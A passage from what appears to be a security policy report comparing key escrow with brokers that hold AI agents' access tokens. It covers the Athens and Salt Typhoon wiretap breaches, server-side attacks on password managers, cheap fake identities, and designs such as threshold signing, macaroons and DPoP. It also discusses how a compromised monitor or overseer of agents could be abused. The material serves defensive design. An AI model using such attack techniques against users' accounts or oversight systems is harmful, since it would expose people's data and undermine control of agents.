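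Key escrow also had political problems. The government asked people to trust it with their keys and to trust an encryption method that its own intelligence agency had designed in secret. The White House declined to rule out legal limits on stronger encryption. The government's main leverage over companies was the export law, which required a special licence to sell strong encryption abroad. When it relaxed these rules around the end of the decade, companies lost their main commercial incentive to adopt key escrow.

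Police did not lose the use of wiretaps as a result, at least at first. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators met encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps, so they are a poor guide to how much evidence police lose today.

### The 1997 objections

By 1997 several governments were proposing successors to Clipper. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that the problems came from the authorities' requirements and would remain under any design. The authorities wanted access to calls as well as stored files, worldwide, at any hour and without the user's knowledge. US rules at the time gave key holders two hours to respond. Any system that met these requirements, whether centralised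 or spread over many companies, had to keep secret keys both closely guarded and quickly available.

The eleven specialists who wrote the report, Blaze among them, had several objections:

- Escrow creates a new way to reach people's data. It is hidden from the owner on purpose, so the person with the most reason to notice misuse cannot raise the alarm.
- Insiders can abuse it, out of greed or conviction or because someone is blackmailing them. A government might also use it to help its own country's companies.
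- The stored keys attract thieves. They also have to last for years, whereas a phone can destroy its key at the end of a call so that nobody can decrypt a recording later.
- The United States alone had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies. For each request, a key holder would have to check the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, all in a hurry.
- Guarding keys around the clock is expensive, and splitting each key in two at least doubles the holders' costs. Everyone who uses encryption would pay, including the great majority whom nobody is investigating.

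The number of agencies that can request keys creates an any-of-n problem, because a forged request from any one of them could release a key. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 17,000 agencies has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of producing a forged request that passes the key holders' checks. The key holders would then grant about 17 forged requests a year. A second key holder would prevent few of these if it relied on the same paperwork. Abelson and colleagues add that a thief who obtained an officer's signing key could use it to request many other people's keys.

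The treatment of signing keys matters most for agents. A copy of someone's encryption key lets its holder read their messages, but a copy of their signing key lets its holder act as them, so a signature no longer proves who signed. The police may have good reason to read a suspect's messages but have none to sign contracts in the suspect's name. Owners don't need a spare copy of a signing key either, because they can revoke a lost key and get a new one with the same rights.

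Abelson and colleagues also thought that a certificate authority was much less dangerous than a key holder. An authority normally sees only public keys, so someone who steals its signing key can forge certificates but doesn't get its customers' private keys. The DigiNotar breach suggests that the difference in danger is smaller than they implied, since one forged certificate let attackers read the traffic of people in Iran. Still, those attackers had to intercept connections as they happened, while a thief with escrowed keys could also decrypt years of recorded traffic.

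The report did not quantify any of these risks, and its claim that nobody knew how to run such a system securely has held up only in part. Microsoft and Apple now keep recovery keys for many customers. But those keys protect stored files, for which the report accepted that users might want a backup, and neither company has to respond to requests from thousands of police forces within two hours.

### The argument since 2015

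After law enforcement agencies renewed their demands, all eleven specialists returned to the subject with four more in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They could now point out that, without escrow, the internet had flourished and the police had found ways to get far more data than before. They also shifted the burden of proof to those seeking access, listing questions that policymakers should want answered and asking for a concrete technical proposal (Statewatch, *Keys Under Doormats*). This was reasonable, because nobody can assess the security of "access with a warrant" until someone specifies who would hold which keys.

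Supporters of lawful access make two main replies. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson who argues that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, that "the online world is no different", and that elected governments and judges should decide such matters, not technology companies. This is a good argument about who should have the final say, but it doesn't address the security objection, because a warrant to search one house doesn't require all other households to store their keys with the same company, as key escrow would.

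The other reply is that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that an access scheme existed, as technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018. If they are right, a scheme would still catch many careless criminals even if careful ones could avoid it.

### Intruders in the wiretap systems

In two large break-ins, intruders got into equipment or records that phone companies had for lawful wiretaps. Neither involved escrowed keys, but both show the risk of providing access for authorities.

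The first was in Greece. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, describes how a software upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone Greece's exchanges, the computers that connect calls, a function for copying a call to a police line. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that the manufacturer, Ericsson, sold for managing wiretaps. That program kept a list of authorised taps, which an auditor could compare with the taps actually running.

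In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software that switched on the copying directly. It tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, his wife and several ministers, and sent copies of the calls to other mobiles. The software kept its own hidden list of targets and removed itself from the exchange's list of running programs. Vodafone began to investigate only in January 2005, when some text messages failed to arrive. It deleted the software in March, which probably warned the intruders, and in December 2006 a Greek government agency fined it €76 million. In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis still did not know who was responsible.

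The intruders altered 29 parts of the exchange's software, so they might have been able to write a copying function themselves. They did not need to, because Vodafone was already running one. It had no lawful use for the function yet, and ran it without the program that would have helped auditors notice an extra tap.

The second case was in the United States, where the law requires phone companies to be able to help with wiretaps (EPIC, 2025). A Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American carriers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). At several carriers, it breached the systems that hold wiretap requests. CISA and the FBI said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject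 to court-ordered requests. The Record reports that they intercepted audio and texts in some cases and targeted officials from both presidential campaigns.

A list of wiretap targets can be more valuable to a spy than the intercepted calls. An official told reporters that the systems for court-ordered wiretaps also cover orders against foreign powers and their agents (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). A foreign intelligence service that read those orders could learn which of its people the United States was watching.

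However, wiretap law was not to blame for the whole intrusion. According to Fortune (2024), officials thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, for which the ordinary network was just as useful. None of these accounts shows that the hackers listened to calls through the wiretap systems. Officials later recommended more encryption to carriers, but also centralisation and consistent monitoring.

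### Keys that companies already hold

Escrow can also arise without a government plan. BitLocker encrypts the drives of Windows computers and is on by default on many of them. Microsoft can store a recovery key in case the user gets locked out. In early 2025 the FBI served the company with a warrant in an investigation in Guam into alleged fraud against a pandemic unemployment programme, and Microsoft handed over the keys to three laptops. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (January 2026) covered the case, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* calls it the first known case of its kind.

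Microsoft gets about 20 requests a year for BitLocker keys. It often cannot help because the user never stored a key with the company, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. The Guam case involved a valid warrant and no known security failure. It gives some support to the GCHQ officials' position, since the FBI could get the keys from Microsoft. It also shows that a company that holds keys for its users' convenience will eventually have to answer to the authorities as well.

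Apple normally keeps the keys to users' iCloud data in its own data centres, but users can opt out by turning on Advanced Data Protection, which leaves most of the keys only on their devices. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read data protected this way. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that month. The timeline in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* includes a later report that the government had withdrawn its first order, which applied worldwide, and issued another for "British users".

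For almost two years, the government refused to say whether any order existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple an order. The tribunal has not decided whether the order is lawful. Apple's first challenge was dismissed in October 2025, but Liberty (2026) reported a second one in August, and a full hearing should follow in the first half of 2027.

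The traveller in Leeds therefore can't turn on a setting that a friend in Lisbon can. Existing British users will have to turn it off, though Apple had set no deadline when the tribunal ruled. But the setting would have done little to protect the data her agent needs most. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple keeps the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars even for people who turn the setting on.

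One question for the tribunal is whether the law lets the government regulate the security features a company offers. The answer could affect designs such as the "Confidential VM", which is meant to stop Meta from reading Muse users' content, if Meta offers it in Britain and the law covers such services. A company may therefore be technically able to give up custody but not legally allowed to.

### How close a broker comes to escrow

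A permission broker resembles an escrow agency in the ways that worried Abelson and colleagues. It holds long-lived access for many people, available at any hour, and whoever controls it can use that access without telling them. Brokers are more exposed to remote attack because they have to decrypt tokens throughout the day for their users' agents. Clipper's officials at first kept the key parts on floppy disks in safes, which was slow but hard to attack from a distance.

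A token can also do more than an escrowed encryption key. A read-only calendar token is roughly comparable to one, because its holder can only read data. A token that lets its holder send email or spend money as the user is closer to a signing key. Abelson and colleagues could find no legitimate reason to keep spare copies of signing keys.

The comparison is limited because Clipper's stored keys did not benefit the people who bought the phones, whereas the traveller gets a working agent in return for the risk. Letting the broker hold her tokens may well be worth that risk to her, but an authority needs a separate justification for using them.

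The case for giving police the access tokens a broker holds is usually weak. Police who want a user's email can take a warrant to her email provider, which can give them a copy without letting them send messages as her. Going through the broker would mainly be more convenient, because one company could open accounts at dozens of services, including foreign ones that might refuse a request. It would also damage the evidence, because the provider's log would show anything investigators did with her token as her agent's actions, and she could reasonably argue in court that somebody else had sent the incriminating message.

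Nobody needs spare copies of tokens for emergencies either. If a broker loses the traveller's token, she can cancel it and reconnect the account in a few minutes, just as the owner of a lost signing key can get a new one.

### The power to stop and the power to impersonate

An overseer can stop an agent without being able to act as its user. The overseer would need a key to sign its own orders, and a thief who stole that key could halt millions of agents. But the thief could not use the key to read anyone's email or take their money, and users would soon notice that their agents had stopped.

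Some of the 1997 objections to key escrow still apply to an overseer with the power to stop AI agents. Insiders could abuse that power, and the overseer would have to recognise forged requests at any hour. The objections about secret access and long-lived copies of users' keys mostly do not apply.

Recording what agents do falls somewhere in between. Salt Typhoon showed that surveillance records are worth stealing, and the Greek intruders showed that anyone who takes control of a function for copying live traffic can use it. If agents' logs are encrypted with a key held by the user, and an authority holds a spare, that is key escrow in the strict sense.

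| Power over agents | Would the user notice misuse? | Does it inherit the escrow problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Using an agent's stored tokens | Often not, because it looks like the agent's normal work | Yes, and the holder may be able to act as well as read |
| Changing an agent's instructions | Perhaps only after something goes wrong | Yes, because the agent then uses its tokens for someone else |
| Opening encrypted logs with a spare key | No | Yes |
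| Copying agents' activity to a monitor as it happens | No | Largely, although there may be no stored keys to steal |
| Finding out who is behind an agent | Not unless someone tells them | Partly, since a thief gets names but no access to accounts |
| Refusing an agent's requests or cancelling its tokens | Usually, and soon | Mostly not, though forged orders are a danger |

A power to stop agents can become a power to impersonate users if designers extend it. An intruder who takes over a monitor that can only block a traveller's hotel payment cannot use it to take the money. But if the designers also let the monitor correct payments, for example by replacing a mistyped account number, the intruder can substitute their own account number.

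## Designs that divide trust or limit what a breach yields

An intruder who takes over a broker or an issuer gains its powers. Designers can limit those powers by splitting a key between several parties, issuing tokens that are of little use if stolen, or leaving keys with the user. They can also replace a central registry with signed messages that anyone can check. Each approach has drawbacks, and most still need a central party for some tasks.

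### Splitting a key

Secret sharing divides a secret into pieces called shares. Anyone who holds a chosen number of shares can recover the secret, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it. The usual method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

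1. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and takes the line 7 + 3x. The secret is its value at x = 0.
2. The dealer gives each holder one point on the line. At x = 1 the value is 10. At x = 2 it is 13, which becomes 2, and at x = 3 it is 16, which becomes 5.
3. The dealer destroys the original secret and the slope.
4. Later, the holders of 10 and 2 compare shares. The change between them is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 7.

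The other pairs also recover the secret. From 2 to 5 the change is 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. From 10 to 5 the change is −5, which is 6 modulo 11. That change covers two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

A single share is useless because a line through it could start from any of the eleven possible secrets. If the slope were 9, for example, the share 10 would fit a secret of 1. Real systems replace 11 with a number more than 70 digits long, and use a curve instead of a line when three or more holders are needed to recover the secret.

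The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. If they add the line 0 + 4x to the old one, the shares become 3, 10 and 6, but the value at x = 0 is still 7. A thief who stole one share before the change can't recover the secret by combining it with one stolen afterwards.

Recovering the key this way puts the whole key on one machine, where an intruder could copy it. Threshold signing avoids this by having each holder do part of the signing calculation. For the first two holders, the key equals twice the first share minus the second. In Schnorr signatures, a common type, the signer multiplies the key by a number derived from the message and adds a random number used only once.

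If the message gives 4, the whole key would contribute 4 × 7 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. The first holder computes 4 × 2 × 10 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11, and the second computes 4 × (−2) = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11. The two results add up to 6, the same as with the whole key. Each holder adds a random number before sending its result, so nobody can work out its share from that result. Full protocols also include steps to catch cheating, and the holders can create the key jointly so that no dealer knows it.

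Splitting a signing key among several holders suits an issuer of agent certificates, because an intruder who compromises one holder can't forge a certificate. However, every holder has to check what it is signing. DigiNotar's hardware protected its keys from copying but still signed the intruder's requests. If three holders sign whatever the registry's front end sends them, an intruder who controls the front end can get certificates signed without stealing any key shares.

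Five servers run by one firm don't count as five independent parties, because one administrator may have access to all of them, and a single faulty or malicious update or court order can affect them all. The low probabilities calculated earlier for k-of-n arrangements assumed independent failures. To approach those probabilities, the holders would need different owners, staff and software, and preferably different countries. Such holders would be slower to coordinate, and signing would stop if too few of them were available.

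Splitting a token helps a broker less, because a service such as an email provider requires the whole token, so the broker must reassemble it for every call. Split preferences must also be reassembled before the agent's model can read them.

### Tokens the holder can narrow

On the Lisbon errand, the main agent may need to give a subagent access to the calendar but not the mailbox. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, points out that under OAuth only the authorisation server can narrow a token. The agent therefore has to go back to the server each time it hands over work.

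Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that its holder can restrict without asking anyone. It uses a keyed hash, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short string. Nobody can produce the right string without the key, or work back from the string to the key. If the traveller's email provider issued such a token, the chain might look like this:

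- s₀ = hash(provider's secret key, "token 123")
- s₁ = hash(s₀, "calendar only")
- s₂ = hash(s₁, "read only")

The provider gives the agent the text "token 123" and s₀. The agent adds "calendar only", uses s₀ as the key to compute s₁, and gives the subagent the longer text with s₁. The subagent can add "read only" in the same way before passing the token on. When the provider gets the token back, it recomputes the chain from its secret key and compares the last string with the one it received.

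The subagent can only add restrictions. It can't remove "calendar only", because that would require s₀, which it can't compute from s₁. A restriction can also require fresh approval from another service, such as one that checks for revoked tokens or looks for abuse, so an overseer can have a veto without holding the token.

A thief who copies a macaroon can still use it within its limits. Only a service that holds the secret key can check a macaroon, so an airline couldn't verify one from the traveller's email provider. Anyone who stole the provider's key could also make unrestricted macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over earlier public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Biscuit, a newer format, lets anyone with the issuer's public key check a token, but its tokens are larger and slower to process.

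Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, tested macaroons with AI agents. Narrowing a macaroon's permissions was 30 times faster than exchanging a token under the OAuth standard, and the total delay from delegation fell by about half. Before the agents start, a small language model chooses the permissions that the user's request seems to need. It chose from over 3,100 possible operations and found the complete set needed more than 90% of the time, within 17 milliseconds. Some of the remaining requests would presumably fail because a permission was missing.

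*CAPMAS* is only partly decentralised. A central service still records everyone's permissions, issues the first macaroon for each request and verifies the final one. If that service went down, agents could keep delegating, but the services they called could not check their tokens. The design also assumes that the agents' code is trustworthy, and guards mainly against language models making mistakes or being manipulated.

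A broker could use macaroons without waiting for Google or Microsoft to accept them. It would keep the provider's ordinary token and give each subagent a macaroon that only the broker recognised. A thief who stole the fare-comparing subagent's macaroon couldn't use it to read the mailbox. The broker's store of provider tokens would still be as attractive a target as before.

### Tokens tied to a key

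Most of the stolen tokens described earlier worked for whoever had a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard that changes this:

1. The broker creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The provider issues a token that is tied to the public key.
3. With each request, the broker sends the token and a short statement signed with the private key.
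4. The provider checks the signature and refuses the token if it doesn't match.

Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* explains that a stolen or leaked token is useless without the private key it is bound to. If Salesforce had required such tokens and Drift had kept its key in secure hardware, the thieves could not have used the copied tokens from their own computers. They might still have used them from inside Drift's systems by getting the hardware to sign their requests, but only until Drift shut them out. DPoP is a standard for OAuth tokens, so it would not protect the API keys that Composio held for other services.

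Google now supports DPoP, but only for refresh tokens, according to *What Google's DPoP support means for your OAuth app* (Owen, 2026). These are the long-lived tokens that make a broker's database valuable to attackers. A stolen access token still works until it expires, and a broker gets the protection only if it changes its software.

Google has done something similar for cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A thief who uses malware to copy a cookie can get into the account without a password. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, announced in April that Chrome on Windows could tie cookies to the device where the user signed in. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reports that this became the default for its business customers in May. This protection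 could help with agents that log in through a browser, if the website also supports it.

Security still depends on who supplies the key. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a central server called Auth that creates a secret session key for each delegation. The website shows the agent a random number, and the agent proves that it has the key by returning a keyed hash of the number, without sending the key itself. Sessions last five minutes for the least trusted agents and two hours for the most trusted.

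But the website needs the same secret key to check the answer, so it requests a copy from Auth. An intruder at Auth could therefore pose as any agent with a current session. Under DPoP, the provider stores only the broker's public key, which can't be used to sign anything.

### Keys that only the user holds

A service can also store data that it can't read. 1Password, a password manager, encrypts users' vaults on their own devices. *The architectural reason 1Password can't read your vault data* (Fillion, Duso and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encryption key comes from the user's account password and a 128-bit Secret Key, and that neither is ever sent to the company. Its servers store only the encrypted vaults.

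A breach at 1Password tested this arrangement in November 2026. The company began investigating on 19 November, after signs that someone had got into an employee's GitHub account (1Password, 2026). The attacker had copied source code, reached the systems that build and release software, and pushed malicious code to backend services. That code downloaded account records for some customers, including names, email addresses and last sign-in times. The attacker did not reach the contents of any vault, and customers didn't have to change their stored passwords.

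The records included tokens from some emailed invitations and account recovery links. Those tokens work only with a company sign-in or a code sent to the user's email address. 1Password lengthened the code from six digits to ten letters and digits. It found no sign that anyone had taken over an account.

Composio's experience suggests that an intruder who could run code on a broker's servers could probably use customers' accounts. In this breach, the same kind of access gave the intruder a customer list. This is the best recent evidence that giving up custody limits the damage from a breach, though the account comes from the breached company, which published it six days after the investigation began.

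The design still depends on the software that users run. An app has to decrypt the vault to be useful, so a malicious version could send the password and Secret Key to an attacker. 1Password's *Beware of the leopard*, an appendix to its security white paper, states that no technical barrier prevents this. The risk is greatest for the web version, because the user's browser fetches the program from the company's servers. Someone who could change the program on those servers could collect the keys of everyone who signed in through a browser.

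The November attacker changed backend services, and the company reports that its apps and browser extensions were unaffected. An attacker who had got malicious code into an app update might have bypassed the encryption. Users of installed apps have some protection because the company signs each release, which leaves evidence if one turns out to be malicious. Letting independent parties check that a release matches published source code would help, as would a public log of every release. Few users would check for themselves, but any who found a problem could warn the others.

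A malicious server can also do harm without altering the app. In *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) studied three other password managers, Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane, which together have more than 60 million users. Assuming that an attacker controlled the servers but the apps were genuine, they found 25 attacks, most of which could recover passwords.

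Several attacks exploited features for sharing passwords or recovering accounts. For example, when a user joins an organisation that offers recovery, the app may encrypt a copy of her vault key for the administrators, using a public key it gets from the server. A malicious server can supply its own public key instead and then decrypt the copy. The vendors have been working on fixes.

Replying to Fedup's forum post *ETH Zürich paper concerns*, 1Password wrote that the study contained no attacks beyond those already documented in its own white paper. This is only partly reassuring, because the white paper acknowledges that users have no practical way to verify each other's public keys, and that a compromised server could exploit this to obtain vault keys. The November attacker had code running on backend services, so a more patient attacker with that access might have tried this. Scarlata and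 colleagues suggest having an independent certificate authority vouch for public keys. This would bring back a trusted third party, but one that never holds the vault keys.

This protection makes the service less convenient. If the traveller loses her Secret Key, the company can't give her a copy. She can set up a recovery code in advance, but she has to keep that safe too. The company also can't search her vault. Removing a person from a shared vault doesn't change its key, so someone who kept a copy of the key could decrypt later entries if they got hold of the encrypted data. The remedy is to move everything to a new vault.

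The biggest difficulty for agents is that they work when their users are away. 1Password lets Claude, Anthropic's AI, request logins from a user's vault on a Mac. The desktop app shows each request, the user chooses which items to release, and access ends with the session. This works well when a user is at her desk booking a flight, but if the flight is cancelled at 3 a.m., the agent can't log in to rebook it unless she is there to approve the request.

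A secure enclave may narrow this gap. It is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to inspect. Fillion and colleagues describe using enclaves for company security reports that need server-side processing. Outsiders can check that an enclave is running the published code. A broker could in principle use tokens inside an enclave while the traveller slept. She would then depend on the chip's maker and the published code, but less on the broker's staff.

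### Identities without a registry

A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner creates from a cryptographic key, without registering it with anyone. The owner proves it is theirs by signing messages with the private key.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, built a system of this kind for agents in September 2026. It uses Nostr, a network of servers called relays that store and forward signed messages. A relay can refuse or hide a message, but it can't forge one. On the Lisbon errand, delegation would go like this:

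1. The traveller signs a message that names her agent's key, lists what it may do and gives an expiry date.
2. Her agent signs a narrower delegation for the subagent that books flights, and publishes it on several relays.
3. The airline fetches both messages and checks the signatures. It also checks that neither the permissions nor the expiry date go beyond those in the message above.
4. If the traveller changes her mind, she publishes a replacement marked "revoked". Every delegation below it then fails the next check.

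Once the airline has the messages, it can check them without consulting anyone. Checking a chain of four delegations took 0.06 milliseconds. However, this design narrows permissions less strictly than a macaroon does. If an agent in the middle of the chain leaves the list of permitted resources or actions empty, which means "no limit", later agents can bypass a restriction set earlier in the chain.

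Each identity also commits in advance to its next key by publishing a hash of it. A thief who steals the current key can't replace it with one of their own, because the new key wouldn't match the hash. When the real owner switches to the next key, the old one stops working within an hour by default. Larsen and Moghaddam say that switching keys preserves delegations, but in their own test, delegations signed with the old key became invalid and had to be reissued.

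The paper lists 19 ways the system could fail, from dead relays to stolen keys. The system passed tests of 17. The paper uses a calculation to address another, the loss of stored messages. If three relays fail independently and each is available 99% of the time, the chance that all three are unavailable at once is one in a million.

*NostrAgent* doesn't solve the remaining failure, in which someone who controls an identity's key publishes one message on some relays and a contradictory one on others. An airline might then see a delegation as valid while a bank sees it as revoked. Relays don't compare their records, so the contradiction might go unnoticed. KERI, an older decentralised system, uses independent witnesses to detect such contradictions, much as people can compare the root hashes of Certificate Transparency logs. *NostrAgent* omits witnesses to keep its infrastructure simple.

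Passing a test did not always mean that the attack failed. In one passed test, fake identities that vouched for each other still earned a trust score of 0.714, compared with 1 for an honest agent. All but one of the tests ran offline or on a small local network. The other tried five public relays. Three accepted the messages and two were unreachable.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose that a key alone shouldn't count as an agent's identity. Their framework also records a hash of the agent's model, measures of how it normally behaves and a link to a responsible human. If someone secretly replaced the model, its behaviour should stop matching the record. However, companies update their models often, and each legitimate update would need a new record. The design gives the airline someone to hold responsible, but it relies on identity providers because humans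 would prove who they are through existing systems such as OAuth.

### Lost keys, fake identities and emergencies

Decentralised designs leave users to look after their keys. *NostrAgent* can recover from the theft of one key, but not if a thief gets the next one too. Secret sharing could help. The traveller could split a backup key between her sister, her bank and a safe at home, so that any two shares would restore it. This would protect her if she lost her phone, without giving her sister or her bank control of her identity, though many people would never get round to setting it up.

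In the local test of *NostrAgent*, a revocation typically reached all three relays in about a third of a second. An airline that relied on a saved copy, or on a relay the notice hadn't reached, would keep accepting the revoked delegation. It can reduce the delay by checking several relays before a payment, but it then loses some of the independence that makes offline checks attractive. Centrally issued tokens involve the same trade-off between fast revocation and independence.

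Fake identities are a harder problem, because anyone can create a key for free. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register identities at negligible cost. *NostrAgent* adds a fee of 1,000 satoshis, a small unit of bitcoin, for each identity. Five fakes could reach a trust score of 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis. At a bitcoin price of $100,000, that $5 total wouldn't deter anyone planning to steal a £250 booking. A much higher fee would also keep out honest users. Businesses will probably want a bank, employer or identity provider to vouch for an unfamiliar agent.

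In an emergency, only the operator of a misbehaving agent can revoke its authority everywhere, and the operator may be unavailable or may be responsible for the misbehaviour. No relay could cancel stolen access for many customers at once, the way Composio and Microsoft did.

A user could authorise an outside group of three members to revoke delegations on her behalf, with threshold signing requiring two of them to agree. They could use their joint key to stop her agent but not to act as her. This would help only with agents whose operators had agreed to the arrangement, which would exclude agents run by criminals.

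Even if all this worked, most users might end up relying on a few companies. Scarlata and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American consumers in which the password managers built into Apple's and Google's products had 55% of the market in 2024, up from 15% in 2021, though Dashlane disputes the figures because the sample was small. The survey suggests that most people use the password manager that came with their phone or browser, even though they could choose from many others. The same could easily happen with agents' keys, with one app creating, storing and using them for millions of people.

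A few dominant relays would be less dangerous than a few dominant apps. A relay could hide the traveller's revocation notice or block her messages, but she could get around this by publishing them elsewhere, provided airlines looked there. The app that manages her keys, however, can sign as her. With one update, its maker could sign as millions of users, even though the protocol has no central party.

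The table compares the designs against the six functions from the start of the report. "Partly" means that the design reduces what an intruder gains or that it depends on the condition in brackets.

| Function | Threshold signing and secret sharing | Macaroons | Key-bound tokens | User-held vault keys | *NostrAgent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | Partly (if holders check entries separately) | No | No | No | Yes, though fake identities are cheap |
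| Issuing | Yes, if holders check requests separately | No | No | No | Yes, for delegations the user signs |
| Holding | Partly (while the token is in storage) | Partly (a stolen copy has narrower access) | Yes, against copying | Yes, if the app is genuine | No |
| Deciding | Partly (if several parties must approve) | Partly (limits travel with the token) | No | Partly (while the user is present) | Partly (if services check the limits) |
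| Logging | Partly (by splitting the key to encrypted logs) | No | No | Partly (by encrypting stored logs) | Partly (it records delegations, not every action) |
| Revoking | Partly (one insider can't stop agents alone) | Partly (if tokens expire quickly) | No | No | Partly (if services see the notice) |
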